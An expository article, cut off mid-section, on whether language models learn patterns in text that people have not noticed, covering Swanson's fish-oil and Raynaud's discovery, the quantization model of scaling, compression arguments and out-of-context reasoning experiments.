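# Useful regularities that language models may learn from text before people notice them

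## Unnoticed regularities in text and what it means for a model to know one

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a vast collection of books, articles and web pages. To predict well, it has to learn regularities, which are patterns that hold across many cases and help to predict new ones, such as a rule of grammar or the usual course of a disease. People have described many of these, but the collection may also contain evidence for correct patterns that no one has stated, because that evidence is too rare or too scattered for any one reader to put together. These are unnoticed regularities, and a language model might learn them before people do.

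In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for knowledge that a library contains but nobody has. He gave a medical example that researchers still use to test their methods.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In people with Raynaud's disease, cold or emotional upset cuts off the blood supply to the fingers. Swanson looked for a treatment by searching medical papers, as Eugene Garfield, founder of the Institute for Scientific Information, described in an essay (Clarivate, 1994). In the index to papers on Raynaud's, the subheading "blood" stood out. A few papers under it reported that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells, according to *EpiphaNet*, an article about a later discovery tool. Swanson then searched the literature on blood for anything that changed those two properties, leaving out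 titles that mentioned Raynaud's. He found that eating fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.

No paper had connected the findings on fish oil and blood with those on blood and Raynaud's. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (1987), Swanson compared 25 articles on the first subject with 34 on the second and found no citations or other bibliographic clues linking them. One determined person could have read everything on fish oil and Raynaud's, but nobody had a reason to read both. According to *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025), a search of titles up to the end of November 1985, when Swanson formed the hypothesis, gives 1,273 records on Raynaud's and 153 on fish oil.

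Swanson and the medical researcher Neil Smalheiser attributed these unnoticed connections to specialisation. Fields that grow too large split into smaller ones, so each stays readable, but the number of possible connections between fields grows much faster than the literature itself. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) calls two literatures "complementary" if together they reveal something that neither reveals alone, and "noninteractive" if they do not cite each other and no third paper cites both. Their claim that a connection was "undiscovered" covered only the printed record, since a doctor may well have had the fish-oil idea without publishing it. "Unnoticed" is limited in the same way here.

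Joining two literatures gives only a hypothesis. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or have some other effect that cancels the benefit. At Albany Medical College, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) ran a test, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*. They randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, the placebo. They then exposed the patients to cold and timed how long it took for blood flow in a finger to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. Among patients without an underlying disease, cold no longer brought on an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came with an underlying disease did not benefit.

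Swanson (1989) presented the trial as support for the method in a letter to a journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*. The trial is fairly weak evidence for the treatment. It was small and measured several things at several temperatures and visits, and the p-values (the chance of a difference at least that large if fish oil did nothing) ran from 0.02 to 0.05, so some of the results could be due to luck. The physicians also gave their own reason for the trial, that these fatty acids help blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood, so they may already have been close to the idea. Few people followed it up. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, searched for papers on fish oil and Raynaud's and found five. Three were about text mining, one was the Albany trial,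 and one reported no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's was part of a rarer syndrome. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009), a review of treatments for Raynaud's, found three randomized trials of essential fatty acids.

Swanson's next case, which linked magnesium deficiency to migraine, received more support from later research. He listed eleven indirect connections between the two. One involved spreading depression, a wave of suppressed activity in the brain's cortex that magnesium can inhibit and that may play a part in migraine. By 1996, Swanson and Smalheiser could cite more than twelve research groups that had since found low magnesium in migraine patients or an improvement when patients took magnesium.

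The method can work, at least when the person using it has good judgment. Wren tried ranking the candidates automatically, without relying on such judgment. He built a network of 112,805 diseases, genes, drugs and other items from 12.9 million medical records, linking any two that appeared in the same title or abstract. These items form about 6.4 billion possible pairs, of which roughly 11 million had appeared together. Nearly all the other pairs are connected indirectly, because a few items connect to almost everything ("blood" alone appeared in 17.5% of the records). When Wren ranked the items by how many neighbours they shared with Raynaud's, fish oil came 1,025th. A more refined score put it 1,512th. Magnesium came 166th and 458th on the lists for migraine.

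Those ranks matter to anyone hoping to repeat Swanson's success by machine. Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, replicated the fish-oil discovery with computer-based searching, but they knew what they were looking for. Accounts differ on whether Swanson also knew. Garfield has him starting from Raynaud's alone, while Wren says he did not work in this open-ended way, which would mean he had both Raynaud's and fish oil in mind and looked for what connected them. Small and Garfield (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, suggested that the true path might have more steps, with one change in the blood causing another. Searching for longer paths would find more discoveries but also many more dead ends.

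Literature-based discovery, the field that grew out of this work, has had modest results. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues count roughly 25 specific hypotheses from the main research groups, some of which experiments have confirmed. They also describe a trade-off in which hypotheses that depart further from current knowledge are more surprising but less likely to be true.

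The fish-oil case shows that by late 1985 public text contained the evidence for a plausible and probably correct regularity that nobody had stated in print. It does not show whether a language model trained on that text would have encoded the regularity, or whether anyone could have extracted it from the model and checked it. People can easily mistake success on one of these points for success on all three.

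### Three kinds of unnoticed regularity

Fish oil is an example of a conclusion whose premises are published separately. Each premise is stated in a sentence that a reader can find and check, but the step that joins them is missing. Such a conclusion can also be a warning. Doctors had evidence that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect against Alzheimer's disease. Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect link across other papers suggesting that it could also worsen patients' thinking, and they alerted neuroscientists.

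A statistical pattern spread over many texts is different, because no single text states even a premise of it. For example, dozens of doctors might each publish a report on one patient who took a certain drug and later lost their sense of smell, a rare side effect that most of the reports mention only in passing. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) lists the accumulated evidence of weak, independent tests among the forms that undiscovered public knowledge can take. Such evidence can be strong in total. Suppose that each report is only 1.2 times as likely to appear if the drug causes the problem as if it does not. One report is then very weak evidence, but the ratios for 25 independent reports multiply to 1.2 to the power of 25, or about 95, which turns odds of 100 to 1 against the drug being the cause into roughly even odds. This calculation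 depends on the reports being independent. If the doctors had read each other's reports, or published only the cases that fitted, the true figure could be far lower.

Ordinary methods for pooling studies do not help much here because they need comparable studies, and case reports are not comparable. Smalheiser and colleagues see the same difficulty in materials science, where each paper describes a few samples. In that field, word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each word based on the words that appear near it) have already suggested new uses for known materials.

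The remaining kind is a pattern that people have no concept for. Any example a reader can follow already has a name, but a disease before its first description comes close. Patients had white, cold fingers before Maurice Raynaud described the condition in 1862, and a doctor could have recorded every symptom accurately. But without a category for these cases, nobody could look them up, count them or ask what helped.

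Swanson's tools would miss a pattern like this. Arrowsmith, his and Smalheiser's software, takes two sets of article titles and lists the words they share, after dropping about 5,000 uninformative ones, so a pattern that has no word for it cannot appear on the list. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes inventing concepts that a machine's designers did not specify as an unresolved problem. The designers of language models specify hardly any concepts. Training produces whatever internal categories help with prediction, and there may be no existing word for some of them. People would then have to form the concept themselves before they could judge whether the pattern was real.

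### How a language model learns from text

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The right answer is the token that follows in the original text, so nobody has to label the data.

A number called the loss measures how badly the model did. For one token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

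loss = −ln(p)

Suppose the text reads "dietary fish oil reduces blood" and the next token is "viscosity". A model that gives "viscosity" a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 on that token. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all tokens.

It does so by changing the model's parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how it turns an input into a prediction. After each batch of text, the training procedure computes which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, and changes it slightly in that direction. Over trillions of tokens, the parameters come to reflect regularities in the text. Nobody enters these regularities as facts, and the finished model contains no line that reads "fish oil lowers viscosity".

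The parameters stay fixed when someone uses the finished model, but the activations change with each input. Activations are the numbers the network computes between input and prediction. Researchers who want to see how a model processes a particular sentence usually look at them.

After this training, a model continues documents. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on sample conversations and reward answers that human raters approve of or that pass automatic checks.

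The loss rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, which can differ from what is true. In 1985, medical articles about treatments for Raynaud's did not mention fish oil. A model that predicted those articles perfectly would give "fish oil" a very low probability exactly where it was the useful answer. But the model might still learn from other passages everything it needed to work out that answer.

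### What "the model knows it" can mean

Imagine a model trained only on text from before December 1985, so that it has read both literatures and nothing by Swanson. The claim that it knows fish oil helps with Raynaud's could mean any of the following:

- It predicts accordingly. Given the Albany trial report with the result cut off, it finds "delayed the attacks" more probable than "brought the attacks on sooner".
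- It encodes the pattern internally. As the model reads about various foods and drugs, something in its activations tracks which ones would help Raynaud's patients.
- It uses the pattern in new tasks. Someone asks it to choose which of twenty supplements to test first on these patients, and it picks fish oil.
- It can state the pattern. Someone asks what might help and why, and it answers that fish oil might, because it makes blood less viscous.

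Any of these can occur without some of the others. The model might encode both premises, fish oil's effect on blood and the patients' viscous blood, but never combine them. Or it might combine them well enough to choose fish oil from the list of twenty, yet answer an open question with the standard drugs of 1985, because those are what follow such a question in its training text. In that case it has latent knowledge, which is information that a model has encoded and could use, whether or not its answers show it. Researchers have measured a narrower version of this gap, in which a model's internal states rank correct answers better than its output probabilities do.

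A model can also appear to know a regularity in one sense without having learned it. Published trials tend to report that the treatment worked, so a model might predict "delayed the attacks" for any supplement. A fair test would replace the supplement with olive oil and check whether the prediction changed. Activations need a similar check, since they may track something merely correlated with the pattern, such as whether a food has a healthy reputation.

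When a model has read the answer, a correct statement may be the least informative sign that it knows a regularity. Swanson's papers and dozens of retellings are now on the web, so a present-day model that recommends fish oil for Raynaud's may only be repeating them. Any experiment that tests a model on something people already know has the same problem. It can show that a model encodes a regularity, or that a method can bring one out, but the model may have read text that stated the regularity outright. The result may therefore not carry over to unnoticed regularities, which no text states.

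## How training picks up patterns too rare for a reader to notice

A person notices a pattern by remembering earlier cases of it when a new one turns up. Training a language model on each case changes its parameters slightly, and these changes can add up even when millions of other documents separate the cases. A model can therefore learn some patterns that are too rare for any reader to notice.

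### The quantization model

As developers add parameters or data, a language model's average loss falls smoothly and predictably, but particular abilities often appear suddenly. To explain both, Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that networks learn separate skills, which the paper calls quanta. A skill might be a single fact, a rule of grammar or a procedure such as adding two numbers. The theory treats skills that are regularities the same way as skills that are isolated facts.

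It makes three assumptions. A network has either learned a skill or not, with nothing in between. It learns the most useful skills first, which in the simplest version means the ones it uses most often. And the frequencies follow a power law. If k is a skill's rank, so that k = 1 is the most used, the probability that a randomly chosen token depends on it is

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive number that sets how steeply the frequencies fall, and ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes them add up to 1. If α were 1, the tenth skill would come up a hundredth as often as the first.

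Now take a model that has learned the first n skills. On tokens that depend on one of those, its loss is some low value a, and on the rest it is a higher value b. The average loss is then a, plus (b − a) times the combined frequency of every skill the model lacks. Adding up the power law beyond rank n gives approximately

L_n − a ≈ (b − a) × n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

Each new skill causes a small, sudden drop in loss, but there are so many skills that the average looks smooth.

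The number of skills depends on the model's size and on its data. If every skill takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for about N/C of them, so doubling the parameters doubles the skills. For data, the theory assumes that a model needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. A training set of D tokens contains about D × p_k examples of skill k, so the model learns it only if

D × p_k ≥ τ, which means p_k ≥ τ/D

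The rarest learnable skill therefore has a frequency of about τ/D. Putting the power law into this condition and solving for the last skill that meets it gives

n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1))

Doubling the data less than doubles the number of skills a model learns, because each new skill is rarer than the one before. With α at 0.083, which Michaud and colleagues measured for one family of language models, doubling the data gives about 1.9 times as many skills but lowers the loss above its floor by only 5%. A model can thus learn nearly as many new skills as it already had while its average loss barely changes.

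This version of the argument applies to training that goes over the same data repeatedly. When a model sees each text only once, the number of training steps limits what it learns. Michaud and colleagues assume that a skill half as common takes twice as many steps to learn, which leads to the same formula.

### A pattern rarer than a lifetime of reading

Suppose a model trains on 10 trillion tokens (D = 10^13) and needs 1,000 examples of a pattern to learn it (τ = 1,000). The rarest pattern it can learn then occurs once in every 10 billion tokens. This value of τ is an assumption, not a measurement.

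A person who reads eight hours a day for sixty years, at 250 words a minute, gets through about 2.6 billion words, or roughly 3.5 billion tokens. If the pattern's cases are spread evenly through the text, this reader would see an average of 0.35 of them. The chance of never seeing one is about 70%, and the chance of seeing two or more, the minimum needed to suspect a pattern, is about 5%.

The pattern is also nearly invisible to anyone watching the model train. Suppose that each time the pattern applies, knowing it doubles the probability the model gives to the correct token, which saves one bit. Over the whole corpus that saves 1,000 bits, about the storage size of 125 characters of plain text, or an average of one ten-billionth of a bit per token.

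Training can pick up a rare pattern without visibly reducing the model's average error. Each time the pattern occurs, training adjusts the model to better predict the token involved, and the adjustment is as large as for any other token the model predicts equally badly. These adjustments happen less often for rare patterns, so later training has more time to undo each one before the next.

Patterns this rare could make up most of what a large model learns. If frequencies kept following the power law with α at 0.083, the skill that comes up once in 10 billion tokens would rank about 165 millionth. The lifelong reader would meet about 95% of the skills up to that rank fewer than ten times each. This estimate extrapolates a long way from models trained on far less text, and it counts every obscure name and fact as a skill. Most of these names and facts are familiar to somebody, since people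 wrote about them.

How the cases are spread matters as much as how many there are, because people do not read at random. If all 1,000 cases were in the journals of one small medical specialty, a doctor in that field could read dozens of them in a year and might well notice what they had in common. A model's advantage is greatest for patterns that are both rare and scattered, such as a side effect that appears in unconnected case reports.

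### Why compression favours shared structure

Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it. A program can use a model's probabilities to encode a text, spending about −log₂(p) bits on a token to which the model gave probability p, so a model with a lower loss produces a shorter file. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, use this to describe training as the search for a good two-part description of the data. One part describes the model and the other is the text encoded with the model's help:

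total length = length of the model + length of the text, given the model

The shortest program that prints the text is no longer than the model's description plus the text encoded with that model, apart from a small constant. Storing a regularity in the model lengthens the description and shortens the encoded text, so it is worth storing only if it reduces the total. For example, a pattern that shortens the encoded text by 1,000 bits is worth storing only if it adds fewer than 1,000 bits to the description.

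A group of related patterns takes fewer bits to store than the same number of separate facts. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 50 drugs cause a dry mouth, and that knowing this about any one of them saves 400 bits. If each fact takes 600 bits to store, none is worth keeping, and all 50 together would take 30,000 bits to save 20,000. But if the drugs all cause a dry mouth by blocking the same receptor, a model could store that mechanism once, in perhaps 3,000 bits, and then use 50 bits to mark each drug as a member of the group. The total would then be 5,500 bits for the same saving of 20,000.

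The shared description also covers cases that the text leaves out. If papers on a fifty-first drug mention that it blocks the receptor but never mention dry mouth, a model that stored the mechanism could still predict the side effect, while a model that stored separate facts would have no basis for doing so. The first model would have learned the rule from common drugs and applied it to a rare one, for which it had far fewer than τ examples.

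Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, makes a bolder version of this argument. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, he said that the largest models have about a trillion connections and train on trillions of examples, so they have to "squeeze lots of knowledge into not many connections". People, by contrast, live for about two billion seconds and have around a hundred trillion connections in the brain, so they have little experience and plenty of room to store it.

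In *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview for the software company Sana, Hinton argues that language models must have found many analogies that people have not yet seen, because they save space by storing what different things have in common. He regards this as a source of creativity. His example is a question he put to GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, about why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. The model identified that both involve a chain reaction. A compost heap produces heat faster as it gets hotter, and a bomb produces neutrons faster the more of them there are.

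In a talk reported by Buntz (2024) in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*, Hinton said that models turn words into sets of features, which interact to predict the next word, rather than storing text and pasting pieces of it together. Two things that share features will lead to similar predictions, even if no text mentions both. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he said that reasoning by analogy comes particularly easily to large networks.

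The compression argument is a good reason to expect unnoticed analogies in a model, but the compost heap example is poor evidence that they are there. The question named both things and implied that they were alike, which left the model little of the analogy to find. People also already had the concept of a chain reaction. In a proper test, the model would have to pick a likeness that nobody had stated from the enormous number of possible pairs, and someone would then have to confirm it.

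Compression can also reward a model for learning similarities in how things are described, even when the things themselves work differently. Case reports follow a standard format, for instance, so a model can save many bits by learning the format without learning anything about disease. The pressure to share structure between related facts also depends on limited capacity. Training lowers the loss and does not directly penalise a longer description of the model, so a model with spare capacity can store those facts separately.

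### Evidence that common patterns come first

Michaud and colleagues first tested their theory on a task built to satisfy its assumptions. Each input is a string of 600 zeros and ones. The first 500 digits contain a single 1, whose position determines which of 500 subtasks applies. For each subtask, the researchers had picked three of the other 100 positions at random, and the correct answer depends on whether the digits there add up to an odd or an even number. They trained a small network on inputs and answers, without specifying which positions mattered. With α set to 0.4, the most common subtask made up about a third of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000.

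The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped. These drops came roughly in order of subtask frequency and averaged out to a smooth curve. As the researchers increased the training set size D from 10,000 examples to 5 million, the number of subtasks learned grew approximately as D^(1/(α+1)), as the theory predicts.

The task resembles a scattered regularity in that no single digit predicts the answer and no single example reveals the rule. There are 161,700 ways to choose three positions out of 100, and each example rules out about half of those that remain. Someone who checked every possibility would usually need only about 20 examples of a subtask. A network that learns by small adjustments may need many more, so the data can contain enough evidence to identify a rule that the network never learns.

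Even here, the theory was only partly right. It predicted that a subtask a thousand times rarer would take a thousand times as many training steps, but the measured relationship implies about 270 times as many, so the network learned rare subtasks from fewer examples than common ones. As a result, the loss fell faster over training than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29.

The researchers next tested seven Pythia models, which the non-profit EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens each. They measured each model's loss on 10 million tokens of held-out real text, and the results were less tidy. Average loss followed a power law with α at 0.083 for the six smallest models, but the largest did not fit. Loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, as it would if a single skill were responsible, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. The sharp drops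 could also be noise, because the comparison included only one training run at each size.

To look for the skills themselves, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. They computed how training on each token would change the model's parameters, then grouped tokens with similar changes. Many of the groups made sense, such as one of places where the next token continued a numerical sequence. The group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 expected from the theory. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they count this as rough agreement.

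This evidence is weak. The same method gave a slope of about −1.1 on the artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4. A sample of 10,000 tokens can also reveal only common skills, so it can't show whether the power law continues down to patterns that occur once in 10 billion tokens, which are the ones that matter here.

Pan and colleagues tested more directly how models learn rare facts, though still at small scale. They trained models on text about many individuals, some of whom came up far more often than others. Early in training, loss fell for common and rare individuals alike, which Pan and colleagues interpret as the models learning sentence structure. The models then learned facts about common individuals first and rarer ones later. Small models learned only the most frequent facts, however long they trained. They failed on facts below a certain frequency, which depended on the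 size of the model, even though they might have seen those facts many times.

When every individual was instead equally common, loss stayed almost flat as the researchers tried larger models, then dropped steeply once the models reached a certain size. Pan and colleagues suggest that an uneven distribution helps because it lets a model learn the most common facts first instead of spreading its capacity thinly over all of them.

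These experiments support the claim that frequency determines which facts a model learns. But the training text stated the facts outright, and one person's details don't reveal another's. The experiments therefore measure how models store rare facts and don't test whether a model would find a rule connecting equally rare cases.

More recent support for the quantization model comes from how loss varies with model size and data. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on between 100 million and 400 million unique tokens, repeating the text several times. Extra data lowered the loss more for large models than for small ones. The widely used Chinchilla formula predicts an equal reduction, because it adds one term for model size and another for data. The quantization model predicts the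 difference, because a small model reaches its capacity before it has learned all the skills the data could teach it.

The researchers fitted each formula to most of the data and used it to predict the results for 400 million tokens. The formula derived from the quantization model had about half of Chinchilla's error (0.015 against 0.031), and a version that made the switch between the two limits adjustable reduced the error to 0.006. This is good evidence that data and model size jointly limit what a model learns, but much weaker evidence that learning comes in discrete skills, because other mechanisms could produce curves of the same shape.

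### Skills that depend on other skills

Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Loss usually improves gradually as language models grow, and their theory can explain this only by assuming that most tokens depend on many skills at once. A continuous process might explain it more simply.

If predicting a token depends on several skills, frequency alone does not determine when a model learns them. Predicting a side effect in a case report requires recognising the drug, following the grammar and knowing how such reports usually go. Until a model has these skills, learning the rare pattern might barely improve its prediction. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization model for treating skills as independent and leaving out how they build on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition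 of Quantized Units* (2026) describes several alternatives, including "domino" effects, in which learning one skill leads the model to learn the next. It also cites a study of partly trained language models, which had learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

A model may fail to learn a pattern that rests on many rare skills, however often the pattern occurs, but it may need very few examples of a pattern that recombines common skills, because it has already learned those skills. If the model can combine evidence from separate documents, it may in some cases learn such a pattern without any example that states the conclusion.

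The threshold τ therefore varies from one pattern to another. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a paper on the design of language models, restates the theory with a separate threshold T_k for each task, so that a model can learn task k only if D is at least T_k / p_k. In the reading example, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens with a threshold of 50 could learn a pattern that occurs once in 200 billion tokens, which a reader would almost certainly never meet. With a threshold of 100,000, the rarest learnable pattern would occur once in 100 million tokens, so the lifelong reader would meet it about 35 times and might well notice it.

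A model's size also limits how rare a pattern it can learn. In the reading example, the model would have to learn about 165 million skills to reach the pattern that occurs once in 10 billion tokens. With a trillion parameters, it would have about 6,000 for each skill. If skills take more than that on average, the model will run out of parameters before it reaches that pattern, and the rarest pattern it learns will be more common than τ/D. It is hard to tell from average loss which rare patterns a model has learned. Sparse autoencoders, one of the main tools for finding concepts inside a model, also have difficulty with rare ones.

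### Memorised cases and false patterns

A model can become good at predicting the known cases of a rare pattern by memorising them, without learning the pattern. How much memorising lowers its training loss depends on how often it sees each case. If it reads 1,000 different case reports once each, remembering one report does little to help it predict the next, and only what the reports have in common is useful. If it reads the same reports many times, it can lower its training loss by recognising each one from an incidental detail, such as a patient's age or a hospital's name.

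Xu and colleagues analysed this in a simplified mathematical model where each text contains a useful clue, which also works on new texts, and a detail specific to that text. With limited data and standard training, a large enough network can rely almost entirely on the specific detail. Hiding random tokens during training makes such details less dependable and pushes the network towards the useful clue. In their experiments, adding this kind of training lowered the loss on new text at every model size. The reduction grew from about 0.006 for the smallest model to 0.03 for the largest, as expected if larger models memorise more. At the larger data budgets, the improvement matched that from training on roughly 1.3 times as much original text. The experiments measured ordinary text prediction, so they do not show whether the method helps a model learn rare regularities.

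Stopping training when average loss on new examples is lowest can also favor common patterns and leave rare ones unlearned. In the artificial task with 500 subtasks, researchers trained networks repeatedly on a fixed set of examples. At that stopping point, the networks had not yet learned some subtasks that they would have learned with more training.

Some apparent patterns are only coincidences. Pan and colleagues explain that a model with more capacity than the regularities in its data require will use the rest to encode noise, such as the exact wording in which someone happened to state a fact. Patterns with few cases are the most likely to be coincidences. If a pattern saves one bit on each of 20 independent cases, those cases are about a million times more probable if the pattern is real than if it is not. But a large corpus offers billions of possible patterns, and thousands of them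 could fit that well by chance. With 1,000 such cases, coincidence is no longer a serious possibility.

The threshold τ, however, counts all occurrences in the text, whether or not they are independent. If 1,000 web pages copy one mistaken claim about a drug from each other, a model gets as many examples as it would from 1,000 separate patients. It could learn the claim just as well and predict the next copy correctly, even though the claim is false.

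## How scattered evidence becomes a conclusion that no document states

Training on hundreds of case reports might make a model slightly better at predicting that patients on a certain drug lose their sense of smell. If no report states that the drug causes the loss, giving that conclusion when asked is a further step. Several research groups have tested whether language models can take it, mostly using scattered evidence they wrote themselves so that they knew the right answer.

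### Out-of-context reasoning

In out-of-context reasoning, a model reaches a conclusion without any of the reasoning steps appearing in its context window, the text it can read when it answers. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of a model that must say immediately who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. To answer Camilo José Cela, the model has to combine her birth year, 1989, with that year's winner, without first writing out either fact.

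The training text states both of those facts outright. In the inductive form of out-of-context reasoning, no document states the fact in question, and each gives only a hint. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, define it using a hidden value z, such as the real identity of a city that the text mentions only by a code number. The training documents depend on z:

d₁, d₂, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z)

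The test questions also depend on z, but they take a different form from the documents:

Q ~ φ_E(z)

Here φ_T is a procedure for writing documents for a given z, and φ_E is a procedure for writing questions for it. None of the documents appear in the prompt. A model can do well on the questions only if it has learned z. In the drug example, z is whether the drug causes loss of smell, and a question might ask which of five drugs a perfumer should avoid.

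If the documents are independent of each other once z is known, their evidence multiplies, as it did for the 25 case reports, and Bayes' rule gives the ideal conclusion:

P(z | d₁, …, dₙ) ∝ P(z) × P(d₁ | z) × … × P(dₙ | z)

Nobody programs this calculation into a language model. The experiments test whether ordinary training has a similar effect.

### The unknown city

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, meaning that they trained the finished model further on their own documents. Each document gave the distance or compass direction between two places, at least one of which had a made-up name such as "City 50337". The five made-up names stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos.

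The researchers compared each unknown city with 500 real ones, all at least 2,000 km away so that no near neighbour would reveal the answer. They asked about distance and direction, with five phrasings for each. Including a few comparisons among the unknown cities, this made 5,045 examples per city and 25,225 in total. They added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance so that the model could not match figures it had memorised.

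One such document shows only that the place is somewhere on a ring around the globe, about 11,800 km from Santiago. It takes several rings to fix a point. The model also needs Santiago's location, which it could only have learned in its original training.

The researchers trained ten models, each with different code numbers and wording, and each model saw every example once. When asked which city a code stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average, although the fine-tuning data contained no such questions. The models also had to pick a common food of the unknown city from five options, with the wrong ones taken from neighbouring countries, and they gave the right food a probability of 57%.

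A model could score well on Paris by answering "Paris" to everything, so for open questions the researchers used as a baseline how often the models gave the same answer when asked about the other codes. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline was GPT-3.5's score before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models consistently beat both baselines.

Two features of the experiment made the task easier. Every prompt, in training and in testing, began with a note that a GPS company had given the world's cities code numbers and that the assistant had access to their real names. This established that z was a city, so the model only had to identify which one. All five cities were also famous. When the researchers tried Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. They could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.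 The models' existing preference for well-known answers outweighed the evidence. This is discouraging for unnoticed regularities, because nobody has written down the right answer.

### Coins, functions and parity

The coin task tested whether models could combine weak, noisy evidence. Each document reported a single flip of one of four named coins. Two coins were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The biased coins landed on their favoured side with probability 0.7 for half the models and 0.8 for the rest. A 0.8 coin is only 1.14 times as likely to land heads as a 0.7 coin, so even an ideal reasoner would need at least 122 flips to tell them apart 90% of the time.

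When the researchers asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model favored 0.8, but the models trained on the 0.8 coin gave that answer a higher probability. By comparing these probabilities, the researchers could identify the true bias for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. This is a small case of latent knowledge, because anyone who read only the preferred answers would have concluded that the models could not tell the coins apart. The models also exaggerated the bias, giving heads a probability of over 90% after training on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time.

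In the functions task, the hidden values were 19 simple functions, such as x + 14 or "divide by 3 and round down", each with a random six-letter name. Each document showed a function's output for one input. The models could write a correct definition for most of the functions but struggled with those that both multiplied and added. Results varied in ways the researchers could not explain. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but almost never managed x + 5, often answering x + 2 or x + 3 instead. They did well on unusual functions such as x + 883, so they were not just recalling functions common in their original training. They did much worse when one function fed into another, beating the baseline by only 6% even though they had practised such combinations with other functions.

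The parity task used eight named variables, each equal to 0 or 1. Each document stated whether the sum of four to six of them was odd or even, which is usually not enough to determine any one variable. After 32,000 examples, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. A person could work out all eight values from eight well-chosen sums, so the models were far from efficient, although the researchers did not try to find the smallest number of examples that would work.

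In all of these tasks, every hint carries a label, such as a code number or a function's name. Scattered evidence in real text often has no such label, and one further task tested the models without one. Each document showed three inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, which the researchers drew at random from a hidden pair. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. But when they had to pick the hidden pair from five candidate functions, they did poorly, though better than the baseline.

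### Learning the answer in training or working it out when asked

A fine-tuned model might have memorised the documents and worked out z only when asked. To see whether this was likely, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the relevant documents in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that had not been fine-tuned on them, and asked the same questions. This method, called in-context learning, did not beat the baselines on cities, coins and parity. On functions it beat them but did worse than fine-tuning. If GPT-3.5 could not work out z with the documents in its prompt, it probably could not do so by recalling them, so the fine-tuned model probably learned z during training.

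That argument is reasonable, but the comparison does not show that fine-tuning is the better method. The fine-tuned model was trained on up to 32,000 relevant examples, while the prompt contained 200. The researchers also did not let the model reason in writing before it answered, though such reasoning would probably have helped a lot.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models tried (GPT-4 skipped the functions task because fine-tuning it cost too much). On the city task, it also predicted distances more accurately, with an error of about 180 km compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. On the other three, it fitted the training data no better than GPT-3.5 but answered more of the new questions correctly. So GPT-4's advantage came at least partly from being better at turning predictions into usable conclusions. The two models may differ in more than size, and both are now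 several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can do.

### Inferring a cause from its effects

A doctor making a diagnosis reasons from a patient's symptoms back to a disease the doctor has read about. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested similar reasoning with three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin replied in German, Albatross gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl used words beginning with vowels. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models on 300 questions and answers about each chatbot, with no examples of its replies. Then they showed the model some of a chatbot's replies as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

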